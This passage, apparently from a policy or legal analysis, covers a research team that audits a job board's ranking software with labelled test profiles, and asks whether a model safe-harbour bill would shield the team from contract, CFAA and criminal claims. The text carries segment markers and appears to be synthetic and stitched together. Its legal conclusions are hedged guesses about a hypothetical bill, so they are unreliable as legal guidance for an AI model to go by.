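**Misleading users.** Every profile states that it is part of a research project, and none is used to apply for a job. If a recruiter writes anyway, the team replies with an explanation. This should be enough to meet the condition in a test of ranking software. If the team removed the statement to count recruiters' messages, it would probably fail the condition.

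**Technical burden.** At 20 searches a night, the team would run about 600 in a month. No large board would notice the load.

If the board has public profiles and the FTC treats its rankings as public, the study probably qualifies. The board would then have no claim over the data collection for breach of contract or under the CFAA or state computer-access laws, and prosecutors could not charge the team for it. The protection would not cover forging an identity document for the employer account. If the board sued anyway, the team would have to prove that it had met the conditions, so it should keep its protocol, the list of accounts and the dates it deleted them.

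The model bill does not require a platform to give researchers access, so the board could still close all 201 accounts on the second day.
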